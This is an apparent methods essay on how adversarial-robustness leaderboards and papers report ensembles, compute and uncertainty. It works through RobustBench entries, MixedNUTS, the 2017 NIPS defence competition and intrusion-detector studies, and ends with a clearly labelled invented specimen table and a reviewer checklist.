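RobustBench's extra-data column does not count synthetic images. The top-ranked network trained on 300 million of them, yet it is marked as using no extra data, and only the note mentions the synthetic images. Readers can therefore miss a resource even when a leaderboard has a column for it, if the column's definition leaves out the form in which most entries now use that resource.

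#### The warning about unreliable evaluation

AutoAttack runs its gradient-based attacks first, then finishes with Square Attack, which uses no gradients. If Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points, the software prints a warning and Croce and colleagues flag the entry. They introduced the rule after a defence called k-winners-take-all scored 18.50% under AutoAttack but only 7.40% when they ran Square Attack with 30 restarts.

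The rule detects models on which gradient-based attacks fail and random search succeeds, but it can't detect an ensemble that resists all four attacks without being robust, as some of the ensembles that MORA later broke seem to have done. Many older entries, including the ensemble in 71st place, are marked "Unknown" in this column.

The two accuracy columns help more. MixedNUTS, the ensemble in 6th place, scores 70.08% under AutoAttack and 69.71% under an adaptive version that its authors ran. For the ensemble in 8th place, both columns show 68.06%, and the table doesn't show whether a stronger attack failed to lower the score or nobody tried one.

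### What the notes reveal about each ensemble

The ensemble entries differ in what information they include and where it appears. The last row below, copied in August 2025, comes from a separate RobustBench table for images altered by blur, fog and similar corruptions.

| Entry | Note | Architecture column | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixedNUTS, 6th | an ensemble of networks | ResNet-152 + WideResNet-70-16 | combination rule, cost |
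| Adaptive smoothing, 8th | an ensemble of networks | the same two, plus a mixing network | cost |
| Adversarially fine-tuned ResNet-50, 71st | ensembles of three models | ResNet-50 | combination rule, cost |
| Pruned networks, 1st for corruptions | an ensemble, each network pruned to 95% sparsity | WideResNet-18-2 | number of members, combination rule |

For the first two, a reader who skips the notes can still count the networks in the architecture column. The entry in 71st place looks like a single ResNet-50 unless the reader sees the note. It has carried that note since at least the end of 2020, when an early copy of RobustBench ranked it 22nd. That copy had neither the column for the lowest known accuracy nor the warning about unreliable evaluation. The maintainers added both as problems with attacks came to light, but they still mark ensembles in the notes.

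None of these notes calls an ensemble unfair. They record a fact and leave the judgement to the reader.

#### Notes get lost when people copy the table

Croce and colleagues also publish the tables on their software package's page. In May 2026, that page listed the same top ten CIFAR-10 models in the same order, but without the notes or the extra-data column. The ResNet-50 entry is clearer there, because its architecture cell reads "ResNet-50 (3x ensemble)". The pruned ensembles are harder to spot, because their architecture cell is the same as the single pruned network's and the only hint is the word "Deck" in the model's identifier.

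Any mark showing that an entry is an ensemble may be lost when somebody extracts the numbers. Carlini, a security researcher, posted a query for the best defence of each year in a copy of the CIFAR-10 table, and his example of a correct answer gives 69.71 for 2024. That is the score of MixedNUTS, which uses two networks, while other years' figures are for single networks. A list of years and percentages doesn't show this difference.

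Each model's record in the package includes a field that comes close to measuring inference compute, "number_forward_passes", which is 1 in the published example, a single WideResNet. Submitters fill it in by hand, and the leaderboard doesn't display it. It is also unclear from the name whether three averaged networks count as three passes or as one pass through the whole system.

### MixedNUTS and its own robust member

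The 6th-place ensemble's robust member would rank higher alone, so combining networks lowered the entry's rank. A reader who sees only the ranking might assume that combining them helped.

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines an accurate but undefended network with an adversarially trained one, without training either further. The method relies on the tendency of robust networks to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, on both clean and attacked images. It exaggerates this difference by applying a nonlinear function with three adjustable parameters to the robust network's logits, then mixes the two networks' outputs.

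To see why this can work, suppose the mixture averages probabilities, with a weight of 0.75 on the robust network and 0.25 on the accurate one. A network's margin is now its probability for the correct class minus its probability for the strongest wrong class. We assume both networks have the same strongest wrong class.

| Image | Accurate network's margin | Robust network's margin | Mixture's margin |
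|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.075 |
| Attacked, robust network confident | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Attacked, robust network unsure | −1.0 | 0.2 | −0.10 |

On the clean image, the robust network is wrong but unsure, and the accurate network corrects it. On the first attacked image, the accurate network is completely fooled but doesn't have enough weight to change the answer. In general, if the robust network has weight α and margin m, the accurate network can't overrule it as long as

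$$\alpha\, m > 1-\alpha .$$

With α = 0.75, the margin has to exceed one third. On the second attacked image it doesn't, so the mixture misclassifies it, although the robust network alone would have got it right.

Such losses would be common without the nonlinear function, because robust networks are usually not confident enough. Croce and colleagues found that most ℓ∞ models on their leaderboard were significantly underconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 points, compared with 4 for an ordinary network. Exaggerating the robust network's confidence moves more of its correct answers past the threshold. According to *MixedNUTS*, the function hardly changes either network's own accuracy, so the benefit comes from how the two combine.

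#### Finding the member's row

RobustBench doesn't link the mixture's row to its robust member's, so a reader who wants to compare them has to find the member in the table. On CIFAR-10, the mixture's architecture column lists a WideResNet-70-16 and its note includes 50 million synthetic images, details that fit the network in 5th place. But *MixedNUTS* describes the robust members as the best models on RobustBench at the time of submission, and the best model in the copy that Carlini used was the variant RaWideResNet-70-16, now in 4th place.

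The variant seems more likely, given the published compute figures. MixedNUTS has 499.5 million parameters on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but inference takes 40% more compute on CIFAR-10, which would be odd if both versions used the same architectures. The table below therefore uses the 4th-placed network for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, where the attack limit is 4/255, several networks use Swin-L, the member's architecture. The table uses the one in 2nd place, and the one in 1st place would give nearly the same result.

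| Dataset | System | Rank | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS | 6 | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | robust member, probably | 4 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 3 | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | robust member | 1 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | MixedNUTS | 4 | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| ImageNet | robust member, probably | 2 | 78.92% | 59.56% |

On all three datasets, the mixture is about one point less robust than its robust member, but its clean accuracy is 1.9, 7.9 and 2.6 points higher. If the CIFAR-10 member is actually the 5th-placed network, the mixture loses 1.0 points of robustness on that dataset rather than 1.4, and its gain in clean accuracy is the same to the nearest tenth.

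Adaptive smoothing, an earlier method that adds a mixing network to combine the other two networks, makes a similar trade-off but loses more robustness. In RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, its clean accuracy is 10.0 points higher than that of the top-ranked network, which appears to be its robust member, and its robust accuracy is 3.9 points lower.

#### An advantage that the rank leaves out

Clean accuracy does not affect an entry's rank. The two ensembles in 6th and 8th place have the highest clean accuracies in the CIFAR-10 table, above the undefended network's 94.78%. The three ensembles in the CIFAR-100 table also have the three highest clean accuracies there, and MixedNUTS has the highest on ImageNet.

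How much it should matter depends on how often the system is under attack. If a share q of the inputs are attacked at the full limit, a system with clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R is right on a share

$$(1-q)\,C + q\,R$$

of all inputs. MixedNUTS beats its CIFAR-10 member by this measure as long as

$$q < \frac{1.92}{1.92+1.36} \approx 0.59 .$$

The threshold is about 0.90 on CIFAR-100 and 0.71 on ImageNet, and about 0.72 for adaptive smoothing on CIFAR-100. A system that is likely to receive mostly ordinary images would therefore do better with the ensemble. The leaderboard's ranking corresponds to q = 1, where every image is attacked.

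However, we can't credit the whole gain in clean accuracy to combining networks. *MixedNUTS* uses accurate members that other researchers pre-trained on large datasets, so RobustBench marks its CIFAR entries as using extra data, but not their robust members. The leaderboard also has no row for the accurate member alone, so readers can't see how much clean accuracy the mixture loses to become robust.

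### Where the ensemble does set the record

The corruption tables show the opposite pattern. These evaluations don't involve attacks, so a weak attack can't inflate an ensemble's score. The pruned ensembles come from one paper, which also has entries for single networks pruned the same way. The CIFAR-10 figures are from RobustBench, and the CIFAR-100 figures are from the package page of Croce and colleagues.

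| Dataset | Networks | Single, corrupted images | Ensemble, corrupted images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | pruned | 90.94% | 92.78% | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | pruned, binary weights | 88.32% | 90.15% | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | pruned | 66.45% | 71.08% | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | pruned, binary weights | 65.26% | 69.09% | 3.8 |

Clean accuracy hardly changes on CIFAR-10, so nearly all the gain is in the column that determines the rank. On CIFAR-100, the two ensembles rank first and second, and without them a single ResNet-18 would lead with 68.28%. On CIFAR-10, a single WideResNet-28-4 ties with the best ensemble at 92.78%.

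Discounting these entries because they are ensembles may be a mistake. A network pruned to 95% sparsity keeps a twentieth of its weights, so up to 20 of them together have no more weights than one unpruned network of the same architecture. The ensemble's total size depends on the number of members, which the note doesn't give. The rows for single networks only approximate the ensemble's members, since the ensemble may combine networks with somewhat different training.

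The package page shows no ensembles in its ℓ2 table for CIFAR-10 or its corruption table for ImageNet.

### Would a column for ensembles help?

A column marking ensembles would be more likely than a note to stay with the results when people copy them, and readers could filter by it. But readers would learn little about resources from a simple yes or no, because single networks also vary widely in size.

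The network in 1st place on CIFAR-10 is a WideResNet-94-16 with an estimated 365 million parameters, scaled up from the 316 million that Bartoldson and colleagues list for their 82-layer network of the same width. MixedNUTS, with 499.5 million, is only about 1.4 times as large. The three ResNet-50s in 71st place have roughly 25 million parameters each, so that ensemble is about a fifth the size of the leading single network. The single network in 37th place, a ResNet-18 variant, has about 11 million parameters, around a thirtieth of the leader's size.

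Columns for parameters and inference computation would cover all these cases, and some papers include them. *MixedNUTS* lists both beside the two accuracies when comparing its method with leading models. On CIFAR-100, the method has 12% fewer parameters than adaptive smoothing and uses 8% less inference computation. On CIFAR-10, it also has 12% fewer parameters but uses 29% more computation, so either column alone would have been misleading.

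Cost columns also don't show how much computation went into training or how many networks had to be trained first. The MixedNUTS abstract describes the method as training-free, which is true of the mixing step, but training both members had already taken a lot of computation.

### Separate tables and separate rows

Some papers compare ensembles only with other ensembles. *Learning from Peers*, for example, compares its method with other ensembles of three ResNet-20s. Every entry has the same number and size of members, so the table needs no notes about them. This comparison can support a claim about how to train an ensemble, but not a claim that an ensemble beats a single network.

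A leaderboard can achieve something similar by fixing the architecture. Ecosyste.ms hosts a copy of a leaderboard for ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted ImageNet photographs, that accepts only methods using a ResNet-50 trained on the standard ImageNet data and tested at one image size. Its "Standalone?" column seems to separate individual methods from combinations such as the first entry, DeepAugment+AugMix. A reader looking for ensembles could easily misread that column, because DeepAugment and AugMix are both ways of altering training images, and combining them still produces one network. The fixed architecture removes most differences in size, but it is unclear from the heading whether an average of several ResNet-50s would qualify.

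"Ensemble everything everywhere" lists an ensemble of three of its own models in a separate row, so readers can compare one copy of the method with three. The row label counts only whole networks, though, not the layers that each one already combines.

Authors sometimes leave ensembles out, as Sitawarin and colleagues did on ImageNet because of the compute required. Without a note in the table, readers may mistake the best single network tested for the best defence available.

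### A limit on computation

An organiser can also let ensembles compete freely but limit every system's running time. Google Brain did this in its competition for the 2017 NIPS conference. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, each submission had 500 seconds to process a batch of 100 images, and any image a defence failed to label in time scored zero. Attackers couldn't query the defences. The organisers ran every attack's images through every defence and averaged the accuracies.

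The results table includes the median time per batch, which works as a cost column.

| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under its worst attack | Seconds per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% | 51 |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% | 126 |
| Anil Thomas | 3 | 91.5% | 26.7% | 97 |
| erko | 4 | 91.2% | 29.2% | 87 |
| Stanford & Suns | 5 | 91.1% | 6.8% | 129 |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% | 17 |
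| Best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% | 17 |

Running time has an advantage over counting networks because it also includes denoising, repeated passes and anything else a program does. In the table, the five best defences took between three and eight times as long as the baseline. The winner was the fastest of the five, and it scored 18 points more than the baseline while taking three times as long. Longer running times therefore didn't guarantee a better result.

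The 500-second limit did little to equalise the defences. A program as fast as the baseline could have run 29 times within it, enough for a very large ensemble, and none of the top five defences used much more than a quarter of the time allowed. The limit was much tighter for attacks. Four of the five best untargeted attacks took between 421 and 497 seconds per batch. The limit may therefore have restricted attacks more than defences, and weaker attacks make every defence look better.

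Readers also can't tell from the time what kind of system produced a score. The baseline is a single network, although it is the only row in the table that seems to name an ensemble. Its label begins with "Ens. adv.", which stands for ensemble adversarial training.

The choice of score mattered more than the time limit. The winner classified 95.3% of images correctly on average, but one attack reduced its accuracy to 11.8%. The defence in 24th place was at least 53.6% accurate under every attack and took a third of the winner's time. It would have come first if entries had been ranked by worst-case accuracy, as they usually are in robustness tables.

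## Write the table and its caption, and check those of others

Readers of the leaderboards and papers described so far often have to work out how much compute an ensemble used and what one of its members would score alone. Authors can put both figures in the table and use the caption for anything else readers need to compare the rows.

### A specimen table

The numbers in this table are invented. The imaginary paper proposes a new defence ("New") and compares it with ordinary adversarial training ("AT"). Every system is built from wide residual networks. The computation columns show multiples of the computation used by one AT network of width 10.

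| System | Members | Parameters | Inference computation | Training computation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Single networks* | | | | | | |
| AT, width 10 | 1 | 37 million | 1 | 1 | 85.0% | 52.0% |
| New, width 10 | 1 | 37 million | 1 | 1.2 | 84.6% | **54.0%** |
| AT, width 17 | 1 | 106 million | 2.9 | 2.9 | 86.1% | 54.6% |
| New, width 17 | 1 | 106 million | 2.9 | 3.5 | 85.8% | **56.1%** |
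| *Ensembles* | | | | | | |
| AT, width 10 | 3 | 110 million | 3 | 3 | 86.0% | 54.3% |
| New, width 10 | 3 | 110 million | 3 | 3.6 | 85.5% | **55.6%** |

The caption would read:

> These invented results are for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the system withstands both AutoAttack and 1,000 steps of PGD on the logits (averaged over members for ensembles). Both attacks target the whole system, and doubling the PGD steps changed no score by more than 0.1 points. Ensembles average the probabilities of separately trained members that differ only in random seed. Each score is a mean over six networks of width 10, two networks of width 17, or two ensembles with no members in common. All systems use the same training images and the same number of tuning runs. Bold marks the highest robust accuracy at each level of inference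 computation (1 or about 3), and any score whose difference from it has a paired 95% confidence interval that includes zero.

A second, smaller table gives the differences that the paper's claims depend on. Its layout follows the one Miller (2024) proposed for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller also suggests a column for the correlation between the two systems' scores.

| Comparison of robust accuracy | Difference (standard error) | 95% confidence interval |
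|---|---|---|
| New minus AT, one network of width 10 | +2.0 (0.3) | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| New minus AT, three members each | +1.3 (0.3) | 0.7 to 1.9 |
| One New network of width 10 minus three AT members | −0.3 (0.4) | −1.1 to 0.5 |
| Three New members minus one New network of width 17 | −0.5 (0.4) | −1.3 to 0.3 |

These results support this sentence: "On a single network of width 10, the new defence is 2.0 points more robust than adversarial training (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.6) and takes 1.2 times as much training computation."

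They don't support this one: "The new defence matches an ensemble of three networks at a third of the inference computation." The two scores are only 0.3 points apart, but the interval includes a 1.1-point lead for the ensemble, more than half of what the new defence gained over adversarial training. Failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that two systems are equal. To claim a match, the authors would have to decide in advance how large a gap is negligible, then show that the whole interval lies within it.

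### Where bold type belongs

Miller observes that papers usually print the best result in bold without testing whether its lead is statistically significant. If the specimen table put only one figure in the column in bold, it would be the 56.1% of a network that uses 2.9 times the computation of the smallest ones. Readers would think the new defence at width 10 had lost, although it wins the comparison that the paper is about.

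The choice of which scores to put in bold should therefore depend on the claim. If the claim is about a training method, bold should mark the best score among rows with the same architecture and number of members. If it is about a budget, bold should mark the best score among rows within that budget, as in the specimen, where a single network and an ensemble are both in bold at about 3 units. Only a claim to the best overall result justifies marking a single best score for the whole column. Bold should never be used to rank scores from different kinds of attack against each other.

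### How uncertain a score is

If a system classifies a share p of n test inputs correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points on 10,000 inputs and 1.6 points on 1,000. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so for a score of 50% on 1,000 inputs it runs from about 47% to 53%.

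This error describes how the score would vary if the researchers had drawn other, similar test images. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar inputs. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population. A leaderboard rank describes the fixed benchmark. A claim that one defence is more robust than another is normally about the wider population, so it needs the larger error. According to Executive Gov, a trade news site, draft US guidance on AI benchmarks also asks evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims.

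#### Compare the systems image by image

Two systems tested on the same images tend to fail on the same difficult ones. A paired comparison uses this by looking only at the images on which they disagree. Each system still faces its own adversarial perturbations, and the pairing is by original image. Let b be the share of images that only the first system gets right, and c the share that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy is d = b − c, with a standard error of

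$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-d^2}{n}} .$$

Suppose the first system scores 54% and the second 52% on 10,000 images, with only the first correct on b = 7% of them and only the second correct on c = 5%. The paired standard error is 0.35 points, so the interval for the lead is 1.3 to 2.7 points. Without pairing, the standard error is √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71 points, and the interval is 0.6 to 3.4 points. On 1,000 images, even the paired interval would include zero.

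Readers of a published table rarely have the per-image results needed to calculate the paired standard error of a difference. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the rule of thumb that this error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. For two systems near 50% on 10,000 images, the smallest convincing lead would then be about one point. The rule comes from comparisons of language models on question sets, so it is only a rough guide for image classifiers under attack. Authors can let readers calculate the error directly by publishing which images each system got right.

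#### Train single networks with several seeds

Retraining a network with another random seed changes its score. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) found that the seed alone could explain a gap of 0.5 points in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points.

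Runs that scored well by luck did not keep their advantage on new images. When Jordan split the test set in half, the best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. An author who publishes the best result from many seeds has mostly found a network that happens to suit those test images.

Those experiments used ordinary training. For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports standard deviations of 0.18 points for the standard method and 0.13 for its own, over five runs each. The spread can be larger. For attacks that change only a few pixels, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports 0.2 to 0.7 points over three runs, depending on the method.

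The spread between seeds doesn't include the error from the choice of test images. Wang notes that no number of repeated runs on one test set can reveal this error. In the self-distillation paper, the new method led by 2.3 points, with a standard error of about 0.1 points based on five runs of each method. If the test set had 10,000 images, sampling them adds an error several times larger. The 2.3-point lead is still large compared with both errors, but a lead of 0.4 points would look reliable from the seeds alone and could easily disappear on other test images.

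To cover both sources, authors can first average each image's results over the runs, so that an image classified correctly by four of six networks scores 0.67. They can then compute the paired standard error from the differences between these averages. Treating six runs on 10,000 images as 60,000 separate results would make the standard error too small, because the same images recur. The averaging method assumes that luck varies independently from image to image, which Jordan found to be nearly true for well-trained ordinary networks. Adversarially trained networks may behave differently, so authors should also report the standard deviation between whole runs.

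#### An ensemble of every seed is one sample

*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) lists building an ensemble and measuring sensitivity as two separate uses of seeds. A paper that trains five networks and averages all five has five samples of the single network but only one of the ensemble, so its results can't show how much a second ensemble would differ.

Reusing networks across ensembles helps less than it seems to. Five networks can form ten ensembles of three, but any two of these share at least one member, so their scores will be more alike than those of freshly trained ensembles. Six networks can form two ensembles with no shared members, as in the specimen. Two scores give a poor estimate of the spread, though a large spread can still show.

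Authors can't use the single network's spread either. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) found that averaging snapshots from one training run reduced variability by 48% on average, so that figure would probably be too large.

The randomness of the attack matters less. When Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four seeds on four models, the robust accuracies barely changed. But if the defence is random, the table also needs repeated evaluations. For such defences, Croce and Hein report the mean and standard deviation over five evaluations.

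### An audit of a study of intrusion detectors

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) compares defences for detectors that classify records of network traffic as normal or as an attack. The adversary alters the features of a malicious record so that the detector classifies it as normal. Alatawi tested the detectors with eight transfer attacks, all built on the same surrogate neural network.

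The attack success rate is the share of altered records that a detector calls normal. Alatawi combines it with two measures of classification quality in a robustness index:

$$\frac{\text{balanced accuracy} + \text{macro-F1} - \text{attack success} + 1}{3}.$$

Balanced accuracy is the average share of each class that the detector gets right, and macro-F1 averages a score that also penalises false alarms.

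| Group | Robustness index | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline models, average | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Baseline ensembles, average of three | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Adversarially trained models, average | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Adversarially trained ensemble | 0.98 | 0.03 |

The first three rows are averages over groups of systems, while the last is one system built from the best detector in the group above it. A quick reader could miss this and conclude that ensembling helps a little, adversarial training helps more, and the two together are much better than either.

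#### What the baseline ensembles gained

The labels don't separate single models from ensembles. Of the 15 baseline models, seven combine 50 to 100 decision trees each: random forest, extra trees, XGBoost, CatBoost, AdaBoost, gradient-boosted trees and LGBM (another form of gradient boosting). The three baseline ensembles combine detectors chosen for high clean accuracy. Of the nine detectors that Alatawi names, six are tree ensembles and one is the surrogate, so the attack on it is white-box.

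We can work out how those nine members did on their own. The test set has 230,879 unaltered attack records and 205,224 altered ones, so a detector's recall (the share of all these records that it flags) is

$$0.529 \times \text{recall on unaltered records} + 0.471 \times (1 - \text{attack success}).$$

The published averages for all 15 models, 0.67 for the total and 0.87 for unaltered records, give an attack success of 0.56, which matches the paper. The same calculation gives an average of about 0.55 for the nine members. Attack success against the ensembles was 0.60, 0.55 and 0.52, depending on how they combined the outputs, so combining the detectors barely changed how often the attacks succeeded.

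The nine members have an average robustness index of about 0.72, so about 0.04 of the rise from 0.68 to 0.74 comes from leaving out weak detectors and about 0.02 from combining the rest.

#### The missing cells

The adversarially trained ensemble consists of LGBM models, so the fair comparisons are with other LGBM systems. Alatawi gives the index of one adversarially trained LGBM, and the recall formula gives a rough value for an undefended one.

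| Robustness index | One LGBM | Ensemble of LGBMs |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | about 0.85 (calculated) | missing |
| Adversarial training | 0.95 | 0.98 |

In the last step of the headline comparison, from 0.80 to 0.98, replacing the average detector with LGBM accounts for 0.15 of the gain, and the ensemble adds 0.03. The undefended LGBM beats the average adversarially trained model on the index and has the same attack success, about 0.25.

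Without the missing cell, we can't tell whether ensembling LGBMs would help as much without adversarial training. Two more rows would be useful: a single adversarially trained LGBM with as many trees as the whole ensemble, and the nine-member ensembles with adversarial training. The paper also doesn't report how many LGBMs the ensemble contains or how much computation it used.

Even the rows of this small table are only roughly comparable, because undefended detectors have two labels, normal and attack, while defended ones have a third for altered records. If a defended detector labels an altered record as an ordinary attack, the evasion has failed, but the label still lowers the detector's balanced accuracy.

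#### What the attack tested

The defended detectors were trained and tested on the same eight attack methods, using the same surrogate. Another classifier in the study identified with 97% accuracy which method had altered a record, so the methods leave recognisable traces. The ensemble may have learned to spot those traces, and an attacker who used another method or surrogate might avoid leaving them. Alatawi rightly limits the claim to the transfer attacks tested.

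The average of 0.03 also doesn't show the worst case. Seven methods never succeeded against the ensemble. ZOO, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, succeeded 27% of the time, so an attacker who knew this would always use it.

Sampling error is a minor problem here, since even an attack success of 0.25 has a standard error of only about 0.1 percentage points on 205,224 records, or 0.3 if the eight methods altered the same records. The paper reports no repeated runs, so we don't know how much the results would change on retraining. It also gives inconsistent figures for the average attack success before the defence, 0.41 in the abstract and 0.56 in the results section.

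The design supports the conclusion that, of the systems tested, the adversarially trained LGBM ensemble let through the fewest records altered by these eight transfer attacks. The design doesn't show that ensembling produced most of the improvement, or that the ensemble would resist an attack designed for it.

#### A study that reports the rows separately

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoid several of these problems in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*. Their defence has a language model rephrase each post, then averages a detector's predictions over the versions. They compared the defence using one detector with other single-detector defences, and the defence using five detectors with ensembles of the same five. They ranked the defences by their worst result over four attacks.

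| Worst attack success on a rumour dataset | Best rival | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 34.5% | 31.9% |
| Five detectors | 24.4% | 19.7% |

The table shows that the defence leads in both rows and that going from one detector to five reduces attack success against it by 12 points. Comparing the five-detector version with the best single-detector rival would have shown a lead of almost 15 points, most of it due to the extra detectors.

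Chai and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times and found both leads statistically significant. But the test set had only 643 posts, so an attack success rate near one third has a standard error of at least 1.9 points in a single run. If all 20 runs used the same posts, the significance test shows that the 2.6-point lead with one detector would probably hold after retraining, but not that it would hold on different posts. The 4.7-point lead with five detectors is more likely to hold.

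### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer should be able to answer each of these questions from the paper. If an answer is missing, that limits what the table can show, even if the paper's claim later turns out to be true.

| Question | What to conclude if the paper doesn't answer it |
|---|---|
| How many models does each row train, store and run per input? | A gap between rows may come from the number of models. |
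| What does one member of the ensemble score alone? | The effect of ensembling is unknown. |
| What does the proposed method score with as many members as its rival? | Neither method is shown to be better for building ensembles. |
| What does a single model of the ensemble's size score? | The ensemble's gain may come from size. |
| Did the attack target the combined output, and did its result settle as the steps increased? | The ensemble's score may be much too high, so its win is unproven. |
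| Do all rows use the same attack, perturbation limit and scoring? | Differences between the rows have no clear meaning. |
| How many test inputs are there, and is the comparison paired? | With both scores near 50%, leads under 1.4 points on 10,000 inputs, or 4.4 on 1,000, are unresolved. |
| How many separately trained systems does each score average? | Count each score as one sample, and don't credit a small lead to the method. |
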